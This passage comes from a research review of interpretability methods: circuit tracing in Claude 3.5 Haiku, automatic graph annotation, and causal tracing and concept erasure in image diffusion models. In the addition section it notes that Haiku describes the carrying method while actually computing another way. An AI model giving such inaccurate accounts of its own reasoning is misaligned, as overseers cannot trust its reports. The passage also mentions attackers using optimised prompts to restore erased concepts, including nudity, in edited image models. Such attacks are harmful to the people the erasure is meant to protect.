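With attention frozen, a direct connection between two features is nearly certain to pass such a check, because the effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights that produced the edge. Effects further along, such as those on the third feature in a chain or on the answer, are more informative. The researchers also choose the strength of the intervention by trial and error and usually report the layer where the effect was largest, so a successful check is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

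In a more systematic check on 20 prompts in the small model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph and compared the change in later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. In a separate experiment, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over the following layers, so long chains of features in a graph deserve less trust than short ones.

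### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the Dallas prompt as their introductory example. A model could answer "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences. The graph showed both. One path ran from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin", joined by a path from the word "capital". Direct edges also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

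Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and those promoting "Austin", but barely changed a group that promotes capitals in general. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting only the general capitals group made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the corresponding "California" features. When they inhibited "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California", Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed stronger interventions. This is the most convincing of the tests because it changes only the proposed middle step and produces the specific new answer predicted, which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not do.

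### A rhyme before the line begins

In the second case, Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model had simply reached the end of the line and picked a word that rhymed and made sense.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line had begun. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that could end the line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for an earlier word, "like", and promoted that word through features for comparisons.

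To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted "green" and suppressed the two rhymes at each token in turn, which affected the last word only when done at the line break. In 25 other poems, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green". The next line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases, usually with the rest of the sentence written to fit it. After a line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

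The insertions show that features at the line break can determine how a line ends. The evidence that they normally do comes from the graph and the suppression experiment on the carrot poem. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the CLT had no features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

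### Adding 36 and 59

The same tools can reveal a method that isn't apparent from the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes the sum's last digit, 5, while another estimates the sum at about 92. Later features combine the two results into 95. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 in 36 disrupted the first path but left the second mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

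Addition was also a rare case in which the researchers could check their labels, because they could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled a feature as responding to sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels are even less reliable for concepts with vaguer boundaries, such as the many kinds of refusal.

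### What the graphs leave out

The figure of a quarter comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who say it is hard to quantify precisely. They describe their published cases as successes and add that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Frozen attention accounts for some of the failures. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but that is unhelpful because it doesn't show how the model finds that word. Induction heads find it, and researchers understood this mechanism long before circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new method is a step backwards in this respect.

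Attribution graphs explain answers to multiple-choice questions poorly. When Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers B. The graph traces the answer to a feature on the tokens just after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In further experiments, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but they had to guess how attention uses them.

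Error terms hide other steps because they feed into later features but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one example, a user scrambles the letters in a request for malware, and Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, presumably because the CLT was trained on little text like this. This makes it impossible to trace what triggered the refusal.

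The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model confidently invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "unable to answer" features were inactive. Because the graph omits those features, the researcher must already suspect that they matter. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

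Finally, features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all twelve, but found none. Larger CLTs produced even narrower features. This specificity is partly why researchers group features by hand, and it makes it harder to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism.

### Open versions

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that builds graphs for openly available models, with an interactive viewer hosted on the website Neuronpedia. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind then collaborated on replications and extensions, which Neuronpedia published.

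Training a CLT remained difficult outside large laboratories. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released software for it and trained CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In their graphs, which still hold attention patterns fixed, about 80% of the influence from input to output passed through features rather than error terms. They cite a replication of the Greater-Than circuit with CLTs but say applications remain few.

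*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, which reads images as well as text, using a separate transcoder for each layer. Features combining visual and verbal meaning appeared only in the higher layers. However, the researchers ran their interventions on the model with the transcoders inserted, so the experiments show that the graphs describe this modified model, but not how well they describe the original Gemma.

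### Letting a model label the graph

Annotating one graph takes a researcher an hour or two, so several groups have tried to automate it. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five pieces of text that activate it and from the tokens it promotes. The model then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 3 to 61 cents per graph, depending on the graph's size.

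They compared the groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs from Gemma-2-2B, using two tests. In the first, a language model reads a description of a group and picks which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to it. In the second, the model reads ten texts and picks the five that activate the group's features.

| Groups | Picks the right feature | Picks the right texts | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
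| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | |

Both tests measure whether a group is coherent enough for a language model to recognise its members, not how often the automatic groups contain the same features as the human ones. The first test probably favours the automatic groups because the pipeline sorted features by the same kind of description that the test uses. People may instead group features that look different but do the same job in the graph. On the second test, the human and automatic groups score about the same.

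Patel and colleagues also ran 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline produced a group for the middle step in 97 of them. It missed relevant features in two of the other three graphs, and the third had none. Suppressing the middle-step groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activations raised it. On arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure already known from Haiku, unsurprisingly, since people had struggled with the same features.

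Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they activate on a few extra prompts built around the same concepts. Their method applies fixed rules to each feature's pattern of activations. For example, a feature that always peaks on "Texas" joins the "Texas" group, and a late-layer feature that peaks on whatever word comes just before "Austin" joins the "say Austin" group. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups, compared with 21 features in five groups in the human annotation on Neuronpedia.

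To compare the automatic and human feature groups, they tried to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about each of the other 49 states by suppressing that state's features and amplifying those for Dallas, Texas or Austin. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38. Random features succeeded for none, and the most influential features, regardless of meaning, succeeded for at most 6. The human result is partly automatic because humans labeled only the Dallas graph, and the features to suppress always came from the pipeline. With one annotated graph, a difference of two states means little, but the gap between either method and the controls is large.

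Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the automatic groups redirected the answer 72.8% of the time, counting a pair as a success if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked. Random features given the same number of chances succeeded 0.7% of the time. Attention was free to change during these interventions, whereas freezing it makes confirmation nearly certain. The interventions also extend the Texas-to-California experiment well beyond one prompt and one model. Success rates on other subjects were less even, at 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names.

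## What does causal tracing find in image diffusion models?

In Stable Diffusion, causal tracing finds many U-Net layers that can each restore a missing style, object, colour or action, but only one such place in the text encoder. Two newer models have no such single place. Other interventions find small groups of layers, or small fractions of the weights, that control what appears in an image, though they test something different from causal tracing. Most of the evidence depends on automatic scores, and a damaged image can score as a successful edit.

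### Seventy layers, one at a time

In 2023, Basu and colleagues adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote 1,344 captions describing an object in a place, an object in an artist's style, a coloured object or an animal doing something. They left out viewpoints and numbers of objects, which the model often gets wrong. For each caption, they added noise to the embedding of the key words, restored one of the U-Net's 70 layers at every denoising step, and compared the new image with the original caption using CLIP-Score.

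CLIP is a model that turns images and captions into vectors, and its training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. CLIP-Score is the similarity between the two vectors. With $S$ for this score and $c$ for the original caption, the indirect effect of a layer is

$$\big|\,S(x_{\text{restored}}, c) - S(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\big| .$$

The corrupted image is the same whichever layer they restore, so Basu and colleagues compare layers by the first term alone.

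To set a CLIP-Score threshold, they asked people to look at restored images for ten captions per attribute and mark the layers that had worked. They kept the layers that worked for all ten captions, averaged each layer's CLIP-Score, and used the lowest average as the threshold for the full set of captions.

The layers that passed were spread across the U-Net, most densely in the up blocks, and they differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layer in the middle block restored only actions. Most other cross-attention layers failed the test, which surprised Basu and colleagues because the caption enters the U-Net through these layers.

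Researchers using causal tracing have concluded that knowledge of visual attributes is distributed across the U-Net, unlike factual knowledge in language models. But U-Net activations also contain information about the image being generated, so copying clean activations at every step could restore Van Gogh's style simply by copying in parts of a Van Gogh image.

The first self-attention layer is the clearest case because it comes before the first cross-attention layer, so it receives nothing from the caption within a denoising step. If both runs start from the same random latent image, its activation in the first step is the same with or without noise in the caption. In later steps, anything it carries about Van Gogh must come from the partly finished image. Restoring this layer therefore can't show that it stores knowledge of the style.

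Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. They restored one residual layer in the down blocks and replaced the whole caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after it. In their examples, the right object still appeared. Basu and colleagues take this to mean that the layer's activations act as a signature of the object, strong enough to bypass the caption. But the same thing would happen if the layer carried a rough copy of the clean image. Restoring the layer only in the first few steps, before the object takes shape, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

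### One place in the text encoder

The text encoder has 12 self-attention layers and 12 MLP layers. When Basu and colleagues restored them one at a time, restoration worked only for the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the key words. They found the same in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger encoder.

This layer is the first to process the noisy embedding, so the patch might simply undo part of the corruption. Some corruption survives because the noisy embedding remains in the residual stream and later tokens have already attended to it in the same layer. But the patch supplies clean information at the earliest possible point, so every later token can attend to it from the second block onwards, and the U-Net receives the vectors of all the tokens. A patch in the sixth block leaves fewer layers in which the clean information can spread.

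An early patch therefore has an advantage unrelated to where the encoder stores its knowledge of Van Gogh. Adding the noise after the third block instead would be one way to check this. If the fourth block's self-attention layer then became the one where patching worked, the original result would mostly reflect where the noise was added.

Basu and colleagues used the result to build Diff-QuickFix, which edits the model by changing the output matrix $W$ of that one layer. To remove Van Gogh's style, it makes the layer respond to "Van Gogh" as it would to "painting". If $k_i$ is what the matrix receives for the original phrase and $v_i$ is its output for the replacement, the edit minimises

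$$\sum_i \|Wk_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W'\|^2 ,$$

where $W'$ is the original matrix and $\lambda$ penalises changes to it. The exact solution is

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

With only one pair of phrases, this gives

$$Wk = \frac{\lambda\,W'k + \|k\|^2\,v}{\lambda + \|k\|^2},$$

a weighted average of the old output and the new one. If $\|k\|^2$ is 9 and $\lambda$ is 1, the output moves 90% of the way to $v$. Inputs at right angles to $k$ produce exactly the same output as before, which helps to explain why removing Van Gogh left Monet intact.

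An edit takes less than a second, about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods available at the time. Removing 50 artists' styles at once lowered the average CLIP-Score between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. After edits to outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States, the images' similarity to the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and their similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

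The same edit failed at the other 11 self-attention layers, so the tracing and editing results agree here. In language models, by contrast, Hase and colleagues found that edits worked at almost any layer. However, an edit to the first layer has the same advantage as an early patch, since it changes the phrase's meaning before later layers process it. The edit seems to break the link between a name and an image, but the U-Net can still draw the image. After the edit for Van Gogh, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced his style, and after an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in scenes of Paris.

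### Different captions for different layers

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing on newer models. The single state in the text encoder was missing from SD-XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and from DeepFloyd, a model that generates pixels directly. Only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL's U-Net passed the test, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong ones.

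They suggest that a single state arises only in models whose sole text encoder is CLIP. SD-XL combines two CLIP encoders, so when a layer in one is restored, the other may still pass noise to the U-Net. DeepFloyd uses T5, where tokens also attend to later ones, so the noise can reach every token in the first layer.

Their alternative, LocoGen, changes the caption for a few layers instead of restoring anything. Most of the U-Net's cross-attention layers get the original caption, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent ones get a different caption, such as "a painting". If the style disappears, those few layers control it. LocoGen tries every window of adjacent layers and picks the one whose images match the original caption least or, when the goal is to change a fact, the one whose images match the new fact best. It starts with small windows and enlarges them until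 the score passes a threshold.

LocoGen considers only adjacent layers, which makes the search feasible. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, which gives 66 windows of five adjacent layers, compared with about 12 million ways to choose any five. However, this restriction prevents LocoGen from finding two distant layers that work together.

| Model | Style starts at | Objects start at | Facts start at | Layers in window |
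|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 of 16 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 of 16 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 of 16 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 to 5 of 70 |

(The paper gives inconsistent window sizes for the last two models, so the table shows the range.)

OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images generated by Midjourney. Its locations match those in version 1.5, which Basu and colleagues take as a sign that the locations depend more on architecture than on training data. The match is weak evidence, because fine-tuning starts from existing weights and may not have moved the locations. Version 2.1 has a similar U-Net but different locations, and Basu and colleagues attribute the difference to its text encoder.

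In DeepFloyd, the location changed with the prompt. The layers for Van Gogh's style started at layer 12 and those for Monet's at layer 16, while those for the US president started at layer 12 and those for the British monarch at layer 6. DeepFloyd therefore has no single set of layers for style, since they differ by artist.

LocoEdit then makes the change permanent by rewriting the key and value matrices in the layers that LocoGen finds, using the same kind of formula as Diff-QuickFix. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it did about as well as Diff-QuickFix on styles, better on facts and slightly worse on objects. It also worked on SD-XL. On DeepFloyd, it produced meaningless images, probably because it changes only the last token of the key phrase and T5 spreads the phrase's meaning over other tokens too.

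### Are cross-attention layers important or not?

The 2023 study found that most cross-attention layers didn't matter, but the 2024 study found that two of them can control an artist's style. Basu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method measures. Causal tracing measures an indirect effect, which is how far one layer's activation can reverse the effect of a corrupted caption. LocoGen measures a direct effect by changing the caption itself at the layers where it enters the U-Net.

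These labels don't quite fit Pearl's definitions. A change to the cross-attention layers reaches the finished image only through later layers and denoising steps, so LocoGen also measures an indirect effect. The direction of the intervention better explains how the methods differ. Causal tracing tests whether one layer is sufficient by restoring it while the other cross-attention layers still receive the noisy caption. LocoGen tests whether a few layers are necessary by changing them while the others receive the correct caption.

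Suppose an image takes on Van Gogh's style only if layers 8 and 9 both receive his name. Restoring either layer alone would have no effect, but giving both a different caption would remove the style. A later layer that already contains the result could restore the style by itself, just as a single neuron restored "Prize" in the "Nobel Peace" example. The name would then enter through the cross-attention layers, and many of the layers that causal tracing finds would carry the resulting image. This account fits both sets of results, but the studies also used different corruptions and changed different numbers of layers, so it remains to be tested.

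### A thousandth of the weights

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, intervene on individual weights instead of activations. They estimate how much each weight contributes to a concept with

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i},$$

where $J$ measures how strongly the model expresses the concept. This is the idea behind attribution patching, applied to setting a weight to zero, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass. For removing a concept, $J$ is the average squared difference between the noise that the model predicts with the concept's name as the caption and with an empty caption. If the two predictions are the same, the name has no effect on the image.

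They tested the method on ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4, such as parachutes and golf balls, and used an image classifier, ResNet-50, to judge the results. Removing at most 0.1% of the weights in the U-Net's MLPs, choosing those with the highest scores, made the target object almost disappear. Removing weights from other parts of the U-Net did more damage to the other nine objects:

| Weights removed from | Target object recognised | Other objects recognised |
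|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| MLPs | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual layers | 19.0% | 20.9% |

LocoGen changes the caption that the cross-attention layers receive but not their weights, so the cross-attention figures don't contradict it. Every caption passes through the same weights, so deleting some of those weights is likely to affect many concepts.

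Nguyen and colleagues show that a concept depends on few weights, but it could still be distributed across many layers. They conclude that knowledge is localised, contrary to the 2023 study. However, their method removes up to 0.1% of the weights from each row of each matrix, so the removed weights are spread through the whole U-Net by design.

The edit also doesn't remove the concept entirely. Attackers who could inspect the edited model and optimise their prompts against it got it to generate churches again in 40% to 48% of attempts and parachutes in 46% to 56%. For nudity, which Nguyen and colleagues removed in the same way, the figure was 68% to 69%. Several rival methods did worse, but with success rates this high, the edited model must still contain much of what produces the concept.

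Some weights had negative scores, so removing them should strengthen a concept. These weights resemble the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Nguyen and colleagues found them by measuring how well the model predicted the noise in five real photographs of each object. Removing the most negative weights raised the recognition rate for cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6% and for chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%, with only a small loss on other objects. However, they had chosen photographs that ResNet-50 recognised and also used ResNet-50 to measure the recognition rate, so part of the gain may come from images that suit this classifier.

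They also removed up to 0.03% of the weights in two larger models to suppress nudity. On a standard set of risky prompts, an automatic detector found 87% fewer instances in SD-XL and 69% fewer in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a diffusion transformer.

### Blocks in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied three models of this kind: PixArt-α, with 28 blocks, FLUX, with 57, and SANA, with 10. They first rank the blocks by how much the key words contribute to the image. The contribution of text token $j$ to image patch $i$ in a block is

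$$\Big\|\sum_h a^h_{ij}\,v^h_j\,W^h_o\Big\| ,$$

where $a^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives the token, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. Unlike an attention map, this takes account of how large a vector the head adds. They average it over image patches, prompts and random starting images.

They test the ranking by intervening, because a large contribution doesn't guarantee that later blocks use the information. They give the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert", and check whether Batman still appears. FLUX updates its text tokens from block to block, so they run it once with each prompt and copy the text tokens from the neutral run into the chosen blocks of the Batman run.

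The number of blocks that had to be changed depended on the model and the subject. In FLUX, changing two blocks was enough to lower the CLIP-Score noticeably for copyrighted characters, while knowledge of animals was more spread out. The top-ranked blocks were concentrated in a narrow part of SANA and more scattered in PixArt-α. In PixArt-α, changing four blocks removed the styles of about 80% of artists, but Picasso's style required six to eight, and Van Gogh's, a standard example in these studies, required about twelve.

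Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a search through every window of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best window lowered the CLIP-Score by 0.0232, and the six blocks chosen by their ranking lowered it by 0.0194, or 84% as much. The ranking took about a twenty-eighth as long as the search. On a separate measure of style, its blocks produced 86% of the best window's drop. The ranking could choose any six blocks, adjacent or not, so a perfect ranking would have done at least as well as the best window.

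They then used the top blocks to remove artists' styles permanently. Fine-tuning only 5 of PixArt-α's 28 blocks worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them. It was 15% to 20% faster, used about 30% less memory and did less harm to other styles. A comparison with five randomly chosen blocks would show how much of this benefit comes from the ranking rather than from changing fewer weights.

### What the scores can miss

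CLIP-Score compares an image with the whole caption, including the parts that the researchers didn't corrupt, so an ordinary photograph of an airplane still partly matches "airplane in the style of Van Gogh". The difference that tracing relies on is therefore a small change in a score that is never near zero. In Zarei and colleagues' search, even the best window lowered the score only from 0.2255 to 0.2023.

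A low score also doesn't show why an image fails to match. To remove a style or object, LocoGen selects the window whose images match the original caption least, so a window that ruins the image could score lower than one that removes only the style. Basu and colleagues found a similar problem when they switched off selected neurons in the layers LocoGen had found, because switching off more neurons removed more of the style but made the images worse. The score can also understate how good an edit is. LocoEdit often changed only the trademarked features of an object, such as those that make a cartoon dog recognisable as Snoopy, and scored slightly worse than methods that replaced the whole object.

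Zarei and colleagues consider CLIP less reliable for judging style and use a measure built to compare artistic styles, while the two earlier tracing studies relied on CLIP-Score. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses CLIP's text encoder to encode captions. If CLIP represents two artists' names almost identically, the model may generate an image in the wrong artist's style, and CLIP-Score may not detect the error.

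Human ratings give a better idea of how much an intervention changed. For LocoGen, five people compared 132 pairs of images and rated each change from 1 (the attribute was still there) to 5 (the attribute was completely removed or replaced). Basu and colleagues report that 92.58% of the ratings confirmed an effect, but this counts every rating above 1. Higher ratings were much less common for style:

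| Attribute | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 4 or higher | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.3% | 37.5% | 13.9% |
| Objects | 92.2% | 62.2% | 39.4% |
| Facts | 100% | 86.7% | 59.2% |

On these ratings, changing the caption in a few cross-attention layers usually weakened an artist's style and seldom removed it.

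## Can circuits be found in models that generate by diffusion?

Researchers have found circuits in diffusion models, but the clearest examples come from small image models that the researchers trained to draw two coloured shapes. In large image models, they can trace what activates a single learned feature, or rank components by their effect on an attribute such as colour. Interventions support many of these results, but none of the results explains the whole path from the caption to the finished picture. Diffusion models that generate text are easier to study, because methods made for language models work on them with few changes.

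### What is harder than in a language model

A circuit in a language model usually explains one pass through the network, but a component in an image model may do different work at early and late denoising steps. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) searched more than 10 million attention maps, although their largest model had only 12 layers. To make the search manageable, they grouped tokens into categories, such as relation words and the patches showing the first object, and averaged each head's attention between categories over the denoising steps.

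Text and image also interact. With joint attention, a path can start in the caption, cross into the image and come back.

Image diffusion models have no output token to score, which is the most awkward difference from language models. The studies below use different measures in place of the logit difference: whether a simple program detects the right shapes in the right places, how strongly one feature responds, or the probability a language model assigns to an answer about the unfinished picture. The choice of measure limits what the resulting circuit can explain.

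### Placing one shape above another

Wang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers from scratch on pictures of two shapes against a grey background, with captions such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The dataset had three kinds of shape, two colours and eight spatial relations. The images were simple enough for ordinary image-processing software to check the colours, shapes and positions, so the researchers didn't need CLIP-Score.

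In one version of the model, each caption token was a fixed random vector plus a signal for its position in the caption, so the vector for "circle" contained nothing about the other words. The largest model of this kind placed the shapes correctly in 84% of images. Without the position signal, accuracy was 21%, because "square above circle" and "circle above square" then produced the same set of vectors.

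Two cross-attention heads do much of the work:

1. A relation head in layer 2 is active from the first step, when the image is still noise. It compares each patch's position with the relation word. For "above", the match gets stronger towards the top of the image. The head then writes a tag into the matching patches, which marks them as the place for the first shape.
2. An object head in layer 4 is most active between steps 4 and 8 of 14. Patches with the tag attend to the word for the first shape, and the head copies in what that shape looks like.

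To test these roles, Wang and colleagues removed each head's contribution from the relevant words. Cutting the relation head off from the relation words lowered correct placement from 67% to 33%. Cutting the object head off from the shape words lowered the accuracy of the shapes from 90% to 76%. The same ablations had little effect on other heads. (The starting figure of 67% is lower than the 84% above, presumably because the evaluations used different settings.)

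Most shapes still came out right without the object head, so other components must also carry shape information. Several heads help place the second shape, which may explain some of the correct placements that remained without the relation head.

The researchers also tested the connection between the two heads by giving the object head an artificial input made of position signals and the relation head's output. Patches in the tagged region attended to "square", but the pattern was weak with position signals alone. This shows that the object head can read the tag, although the test skips the layers between the two heads.

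Similar relation heads appeared in three of the four model sizes. The smallest model, with three layers, had none and placed only about 5% of shapes correctly by a strict measure.

### The same task with a different circuit

Wang and colleagues also trained models with T5, a pretrained text encoder whose self-attention mixes information from the whole caption into each token. The largest model placed the shapes correctly 81% of the time, about as often as with random vectors, but it had no clear relation head of the first kind. Hiding the relation words from the model had little effect, whereas hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy by 50% for shapes, for matching colours to shapes and for placement.

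The model was evidently reading "above" from the word "circle". To examine this, the researchers approximated T5's vector for the second shape word as a sum of four parts:

$$V \approx V_{\text{second shape}} + V_{\text{second colour}} + V_{\text{first shape}} + V_{\text{relation}} .$$

The relation part accounted for about 12% of the variation in T5's vectors, and 21% after the diffusion model first processed them. In a caption that said "lower left", the researchers subtracted the "lower left" part from the second shape word's vector and added three times the "lower right" part. In their examples, the objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours, even though the caption still said "lower left". Having to triple the new part may mean that other tokens still carried the old relation. Consistent with this, hiding the first shape word lowered placement accuracy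 by 15%.

This circuit explains a strange weakness. Adding "the" before the second shape doesn't change the caption's meaning, but it changes the vector that T5 produces for the shape word:

| Caption | Correct placement, random vectors | Correct placement, T5 |
|---|---|---|
| "square is above circle" | 84.3% | 80.8% |
| "square is above the circle" | 86.2% | 49.8% |
| "square above the circle" | 84.2% | 40.0% |

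The T5 model still drew the right shapes in the right colours, but its placement errors tended to be in one direction. The test captions covered all eight relations, so the average horizontal offset between the two shapes should have been close to zero. Without "the", it was under one pixel. With "the" in the second caption, it was about 34 pixels in an image 128 pixels wide. The model seems to interpret the change in the shape word's vector as a relation.

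It is less clear whether large models use either circuit. Wang and colleagues applied the same tools to PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained public model, which showed real ability on only 8 of 30 object pairs. Hiding tokens suggested that both the relation word and the object words carried spatial information, and a few attention heads seemed strongly involved. A toy model can show that a mechanism is learnable, but these two toy models learned different mechanisms for the same task, so it is risky to assume that a larger model uses a particular one.

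### Tracing one feature through FLUX

A more direct approach is to build attribution graphs for a large model. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted circuit tracing to FLUX.1 schnell, which they ran with four denoising steps. The model's first 19 blocks process the caption and the image in separate streams, which have their own MLPs and interact only through joint attention. The researchers trained one transcoder per stream in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in total.

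The inputs to an MLP look quite different at different noise levels, so each transcoder also receives the step number $t$. It uses this to rescale and shift its input $x$ before looking for features:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot \big(1+\text{scale}(t)\big) + \text{shift}(t) ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Without this adjustment, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

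A graph needs a target, and here the target is another feature, such as one that responds to a cat's eyes, at one image patch and one denoising step. As in the language-model version, Mazur and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and add error terms for whatever the transcoders miss. The target's input before its threshold, $h$, is then exactly a constant plus the contributions of earlier features, error terms and the model's raw inputs. A feature $s$ contributes

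$$A_s = z_s\,(g \odot \gamma)^\top d_s ,$$

where $z_s$ is its activation and $d_s$ is the vector it writes. The gradient $g$ gives the sensitivity of $h$ to the stream at that point, and $\gamma$ is a gate by which the block scales its MLP output. The gate depends on the denoising step but stays constant within one graph. Because $h$ has a value even below the threshold, a graph can also explain why its target stayed inactive.

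One backward pass gives all the direct contributions to the target. The algorithm then picks the sources that seem to influence the target most, runs a backward pass for each, and repeats until it has used 1,000 passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end GPU. A feature counts separately at every patch where it is active, so a typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes. Summing each feature's contributions across positions reduces this to about 1,000, and pruning removes more than half of those. Summing can hide a feature that contributes positively to the target at one patch and negatively at another.

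### From the caption to the picture

Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps and measured how much of the attribution came from the text stream. They repeated this on two other models, at steps with similar noise levels:

| Model | Text share at first step | Text share at last step |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 89.9% | 5.4% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 77.9% | 6.1% |
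| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 91.5% | 36.1% |

In FLUX.1 schnell, the share of edges that cross between text and image also fell, from 14.9% to 2.0%. The text share fell for all 20 features.

The high share at the first step is partly inevitable, because an image that is still pure noise contributes little. Earlier work had also shown that models rely on the caption mainly in the early steps. The graphs also show where the change happens. By the last step, for example, most edges from the image stream start in the first two blocks or in blocks 4 to 7.

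An intervention confirmed the overall pattern. Multiplying the activations of a group of text features for "cat" by −30 during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of 36 images. Doing the same in the last two steps never removed it. This intervention is much stronger than switching the features off, so the early result doesn't measure how much they normally contribute. The late result is more convincing because even such a strong intervention failed to remove the cat.

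### A white stop sign

FLUX tends to make stop signs red even when the caption asks for white. In the graph for an image feature that responds to red areas, text features active on "stop sign" raised the red feature's input, and text features for "white" lowered it. In a test of three captions with 30 images each, suppressing the red feature alone produced the requested colour in a minority of images. Suppressing three of its sources as well produced that colour in 26 to 30 of the 30 images for each caption.

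The larger group might have worked better simply because it had four features instead of one. Mazur and colleagues therefore compared several ways of choosing the three companions, using eight captions and 30 images for each. An annotator labelled the results without knowing which method had produced them:

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
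| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| With the three most active on the caption | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With three that distinguish the caption from a neutral one | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| With three that tend to be active alongside it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| With three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

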